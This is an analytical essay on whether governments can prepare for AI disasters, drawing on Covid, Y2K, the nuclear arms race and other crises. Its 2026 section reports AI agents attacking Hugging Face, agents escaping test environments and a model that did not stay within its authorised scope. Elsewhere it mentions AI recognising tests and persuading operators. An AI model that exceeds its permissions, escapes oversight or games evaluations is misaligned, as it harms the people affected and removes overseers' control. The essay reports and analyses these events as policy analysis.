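
A better objection is that AI gives governments more time than Covid did but a much vaguer idea of what to prepare for. Coogan notes in *AI Is Not Covid* that people in technology already understood in February 2020 how quickly a virus could spread, because they see exponential curves everywhere. They could reason from a known mechanism. Without restrictions, cases doubled roughly every three days, so 100 infections could become 100,000 in a month, and each infection carried a roughly known chance of death. METR estimates that the length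 of task AI can complete doubled every 89 days. At that rate a thousandfold increase takes about two and a half years, and nobody knows how much harm would come with the ability to complete longer tasks.

Shumer also chose a warning that came true. He could equally have chosen February 1976, when a new swine flu killed a soldier at an American army base. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some recipients developed a disorder that can cause paralysis.

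The columnist Thomas Friedman, in *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, blames both Covid and the attacks of September 2001 on a failure of imagination. He accepts that experts had prepared in theory, but thinks few really pictured what was coming. For Covid this seems doubtful. In 2019 American officials ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which travellers brought a respiratory virus from China and 110 million Americans fell ill. The exercise exposed shortages of supplies and confusion about which agency was in charge. Officials had imagined a pandemic in some detail, but had not fixed these problems when Covid arrived a few months later.

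### Crowds and the officials who fear them

The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli found that people rarely flee in a frenzy without regard for anyone else. They are more likely to help one another, beginning with family, friends and colleagues. Quarantelli began studying panic in the early 1950s, and in 1963 he helped found the Disaster Research Center, which went on to study hundreds of floods, fires, earthquakes and explosions. His findings bear on whether to warn the public about a danger, because one reason people give for keeping quiet is that the public might panic.

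Underreaction is often the bigger problem. When fire broke out at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky in 1977, a teenage busboy walked on stage, interrupted the comedians and pointed to the exits. Some of the audience thought he was part of the act. The fire killed 165 people. At the World Trade Center in 2001, about 99 percent of the people below the impact floors got out, mostly in good order, though many first stopped to gather belongings or ask others what was going on.

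Lee Clarke, another sociologist, reviewed this research in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002). In a later paper, he and Caron Chess argued that the people in charge are sometimes the ones to worry about, because they act on an expectation of panic. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans moved police from rescue work to stopping looters, partly because of reports of violence that turned out to be largely false.

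This is a good reason not to hide a warning about an approaching flood or fire, but it is less certain that it applies to AI. People in a burning building can see the danger and the way out, and they can easily help a neighbour. But when savers hear a rumour about their bank, each may be sensible to withdraw money, even though the bank will fail if they all do. A warning that AI will wipe out a profession or an industry could produce something like a bank run, with students abandoning courses and investors selling shares, even though none of them would be panicking in Quarantelli's sense.

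### Prepared on paper

In October 2019, two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases of Covid, three organisations published the Global Health Security Index. It gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics.

| Country | Score in 2019 | Rank | Reported Covid deaths per million by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.5 | 1 | about 2,500 |
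| United Kingdom | 77.9 | 2 | more than 2,000 |
| South Korea | 70.2 | 9 | about 110 |
| Japan | 59.8 | 21 | about 150 |
| New Zealand | 54.0 | 35 | about 10 |
| Vietnam | 49.1 | 50 | about 330 |

These six countries were picked as examples, so the index may not be as misleading as they make it look. Worldwide, whether its scores predicted outcomes depends on how researchers count. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infections. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. The study estimated that, if this link is causal, raising trust between people to Danish levels everywhere might have cut infections by about 40 percent.

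A study in *BMJ Global Health* the following year allowed for the fact that poorer countries leave more deaths unrecorded and have younger populations, and found that higher scores did go with fewer excess deaths. Some of the researchers had helped produce the index, so they had a stake in the result, but both corrections are reasonable.

Even on the more favorable reading, the index measured a country's resources, not whether its leaders would use them. The United States had excellent laboratories, but its health agency distributed a faulty test, and for weeks other laboratories could not easily use their own. South Korea handled a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, badly, and then changed the law so that regulators could approve tests in an emergency. They had approved one by early February 2020. Britain had planned mainly for influenza, and the official Covid inquiry concluded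 in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

Someone ranking countries on their readiness for AI would probably count research institutes, published strategies and expert staff. The Covid record suggests also asking who has the authority to act without waiting for permission, and whether the public will go along with it.

### When nothing happens

Successful preparation can look like a false alarm. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 1 January 2000 as a date in 1900. Companies and governments spent roughly $300 billion on the problem. The day passed with few serious failures, and many people decided the problem had been a hoax.

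The fault caused real failures. A Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills in 1997 because they crashed whenever a customer paid with a card that expired in 2000. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that nobody had properly fixed miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and doctors gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

It is harder to say whether the work was worth $300 billion. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that Italy, Russia and many small firms did much less and also had few problems. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from repairs that software makers had already made for everyone. Both sides are probably partly right. Because the shared repairs also protected people who had paid nothing, comparing the prepared with the unprepared doesn't clearly show how much the work helped.

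Voters would have the same difficulty judging spending to prevent an AI disaster. Suppose a government spends $300 billion to reduce the chance of a $30 trillion disaster from 1 percent to zero. The spending just breaks even, because it prevents an expected loss of $300 billion. But there was a 99 percent chance that no disaster would have happened anyway, so a decade without one would give voters almost no evidence of whether the money was well spent.

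The Year 2000 problem was also unusually easy to prepare for. Everyone knew the date, and engineers could set a test machine's clock forward and see what happened. Developers can stage tests for AI too, but an AI system, unlike a payroll program, may recognize that it is being tested.

Friedman says he would rather warn of a wolf that never comes than be eaten by one. But false alarms can do harm too. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that more people died where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. Friedman does say what would make him stop warning, beginning with the United States and China jointly defending water systems, power grids and the internet.

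Critics think people have raised far too many false alarms about technology. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier threats that were predicted to end civilisation. It finds no similar fears in the early Industrial Revolution and suggests that something in modern culture creates a demand for such predictions, though it accepts that each must be judged on its own reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), by the political scientist John Mueller, collects confident predictions of catastrophe. In 1979, for instance, Hans Morgenthau, one of the most respected scholars of international relations, declared that the world was moving unavoidably towards a nuclear third world war.

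Morgenthau's error should make us trust confident forecasters less. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to record that a prediction of it was correct. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* makes this point about Freda Kirchwey, the magazine's editor in 1945, who argued days after Hiroshima that only a powerful international body could prevent the bomb from ending humanity. Some alarms, such as the one about the ozone layer, led people to act, and a list like Mueller's can't distinguish these from alarms that were wrong.

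### What followed Hiroshima

In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, said AI could be the security threat of the decade and warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). She argued that countries reached agreements on nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima had shown what the weapons could do (quoted in stol.it, *Britische Ministerin warnt vor desaströsen Folgen durch KI*).

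But agreements to control nuclear weapons came slowly. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The Soviet Union refused. It tested its own bomb in 1949, and both countries had hydrogen bombs within a few years. The first treaty to limit testing and the "hotline", a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, came in 1963, shortly after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, when the world had nearly 40,000 nuclear weapons.

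So the near miss of 1962 seems to have done more for agreement than the destruction of two cities, likely because both sides felt threatened. In 1962 either side could have destroyed much of the other. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union saw what it lacked, and Stalin gave his bomb project top priority within weeks. If a government or an army used AI to win a quick victory, its rivals might well decide, as Stalin did, that they urgently needed the same capability.

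In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) puts the probability of some AI disaster above 90 percent, but he doubts that one disaster would be enough to make the world change course. A few governments controlled the early development of nuclear weapons, whereas AI is more like ten Manhattan Projects run by competing companies. Nothing as clear as mutually assured destruction restrains the United States and China. The first disaster also won't hurt every country, company and person equally, so some will see no reason to change.

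A contributor to *AI Hiroshima*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is even more pessimistic and expects people to treat small AI accidents as encouragement, because surviving a disaster is evidence that such disasters are survivable. People react this way to accidents with some technologies but not others. Aviation regulators have learned from crashes for decades, helped by investigators with legal powers and by an industry that loses customers after crashes.

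*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, objects to equating AI with a single nuclear attack because doing so invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Its title suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison, in which smoke from burning cities would dim the sun and harvests would fail far from any bomb. A harm like that might never produce the single catastrophic event that Cooper and Garton Ash have in mind.

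### Forty-three studies of the nuclear analogy

Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what scholars have learned from comparing AI with nuclear technology. She searched academic databases and the web for works mainly about governing AI that draw explicitly on nuclear history or theory, then added others from their reference lists. She sorted the resulting 43 works by the problem they address.

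| Problem | Nuclear precedent | Lesson that scholars draw | Difference that limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a technology early | Secrecy among physicists; the Baruch Plan | Secrets leak, and rivals reject a plan that locks in the leader's advantage | Private companies build most AI |
| Stability between rivals | Mutually assured destruction | The threat of sabotage might deter a dash for superintelligence | AI is a general-purpose technology, not one kind of weapon |
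| International agreements | Nuclear inspections and controls on uranium | Governments could track the specialised chips that AI needs | Chips emit no radiation, and people can copy a finished model |
| Safety at home | Reactor licensing and liability | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit | Developers understand much less of how their systems work |

Before the Second World War, Leó Szilárd tried to persuade fellow physicists not to publish research on fission. Scholars credit him with limited success at best. Toby Ord concludes from the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project that a developer who plans to build powerful AI in secret and then finish the safety work will probably have rivals close behind and very little time to finish it.

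Hatz accepts that AI differs from nuclear weapons but argues that the comparison is still useful. In Hatz's view, it provides a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, shows what will not work, and makes bold proposals respectable, since Niels Bohr once proposed international control of the bomb to Churchill and Roosevelt.

That defence is a little too broad, because no comparison could fail if similarities support a policy and differences count as cautionary lessons. The review also excluded works that discuss the analogy without studying a nuclear case closely, or that make no recommendations for AI, so it probably missed some critics who find the analogy useless. Hatz does cite several such critics elsewhere in the chapter.

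Bartha's question, whether the same cause operates in both cases, is a stricter test that can be applied to uranium. Inspectors can find bomb programmes because enriching uranium takes large plants and scarce material. Training the most advanced AI also depends on large sites and scarce chips, so the same cause operates there, although chips are harder to detect. This no longer holds after training, because a thief can copy a trained model, unlike a bomb, and running the model takes far less computing power than training it. The nuclear precedent therefore supports controls on training much better than controls on models that have already left their developers' control.

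### Whether to count on a crisis

Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks agreement may have to wait for something to go wrong. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that competing interests and weak enforcement are the obstacle, rather than a lack of foresight. The United States and China each want the advantage, smaller countries want access to the technology, and international bodies can't enforce anything. A crisis could briefly leave governments worse off doing nothing than cooperating. The researchers don't want a crisis, but they do want governments to have plans ready for one.

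Two examples show why plans matter. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another, partly because they could negotiate through the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers, bankers and officials understood how the panic spread, and every large economy was suffering at once. New rules on bank capital followed, though poorer countries had little say in them.

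The third example is WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and demanded payment. It cost England's health service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web address that the program was checking for. WannaCry got in through a known flaw. Microsoft had published a free fix two months earlier, and the health service's own digital agency had told hospitals to install it, but many hadn't.

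Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the response to a crisis depends on how people describe it, whose authority they accept, whether suitable institutions exist, and whether the main parties want the same thing. They recommend draft treaties with agreed limits, safety institutes with emergency powers, ways to shut models down, and private channels between rival governments.

Most of these preparations make sense even to people who doubt the theory. The theory rests on crises that led to reform, and a fairer sample would include crises that did not, such as the 1979 anthrax leak from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat and did not admit the truth until 1992, and the treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspection system. Companies hold most of the records of what AI systems do, so an AI accident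 could also stay hidden, or people could argue for months about its cause.

Garton Ash calls the Chatham House paper too optimistic, but they agree on more than this implies. The paper says the best prospects come from a crisis that hurts all the major powers alike, and Garton Ash doubts that the first AI disaster will be of that kind. Neither explains how governments could learn from a disaster that left nobody able to respond, and in that case only an agreement made beforehand would help.

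### The response to AI in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small crisis of the sort that might have prompted action. OpenAI's agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th. OpenAI worked out only on the 20th that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026. Garton Ash wrote the following month that agents from Anthropic and Meta had also escaped their test environments, and that more than a thousand insiders at leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a deliberate slowdown.

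In September Dario Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Altman told the UN Security Council that even a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe would be unacceptable (Bryant, 2026, *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic*). At the end of the month, according to the Associated Press, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would "self-police".

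It helps to separate what people said from what anyone had to do.

| Response in 2026 | What it involved | Who could drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Asked some companies to let the government review powerful models 30 days before release | The companies |
| Insiders' letter, by August | Called for a slowdown | It bound nobody |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, August and September | Stopped some training and testing | Each company |
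| US–China dialogue, September | Set up talks and a channel for discussing AI incidents | Either government |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Each company |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Only lawmakers or the courts |

Only the measure in the last row is law, and New York had passed it before the events of the summer. The European Union also has binding rules for AI, but in July it postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Orlando Sentinel's *Out Of Control* (2026) exaggerates slightly when it says that no limits or laws are on the horizon. Its claim that governments have done less about AI than they once did about nuclear weapons is better supported. The United States passed a law putting nuclear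 technology under a civilian commission within a year of Hiroshima. That was easier than regulating AI because the government already owned the technology.

The pauses had an effect while they lasted, since OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run and later shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. But a company that decides on its own to stop training can also reverse that decision. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, distrusts the sudden agreement and says that rational decisions are least likely once everybody is talking about a subject. He also reports the objection of David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who says that the companies face enormous lawsuits if their models enable an attack, and that they want to form a cartel and police their competitors in the name of safety.

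Ferguson nevertheless thinks the real reason for the pause is the evidence of what the models can do. He and Sacks could both be right, because a company can be truly alarmed and also prefer rules that suit it. Part of Ferguson's case is weak. He asks five chatbots for the probability that AI will kill everyone within ten years and treats their answers as admissions, but a chatbot's answer largely reflects what people have written about the question.

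*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson 2026), a working paper from June, described two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China, restrained only by money and physical limits. *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson 2026) called for the kind of doctrine and arms control that steadied the Cold War. The dialogue that followed the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping is a small step towards this. A channel for discussing incidents resembles the 1963 hotline more than a limit on weapons, and even the hotline was set up only after the near-catastrophe of the Cuban missile crisis.

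In early October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", and New York's city council questioned people from the AI companies. The confusion over agencies in the 2019 exercise showed that having an official in charge could matter a great deal in an emergency, but he would need the power to give orders as well as hold meetings.

Nearly all of these measures concern the companies that make AI, and preparing everyone else is a separate task. In GZERO Media's *The AI risks being ignored* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that talk of extinction distracts from near-certain crises, such as ransomware and market disruption. An UnHerd article (2026) argues that attempts to stop AI development are futile and that governments should strengthen infrastructure instead, citing a fire at one electricity substation that closed Heathrow Airport.

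A government can repair its power grid and regulate AI companies in the same year, so these are not alternatives. But infrastructure work has the practical advantage that people who disagree about superintelligence can still agree to pay for it. A water company that can run its pumps by hand, for example, is safer from AI agents, ordinary criminals and bad software updates. None of the measures in the table funds this work. Sturdier infrastructure also wouldn't help someone who had lost their job, or protect against an AI system that had persuaded the operators to help it.
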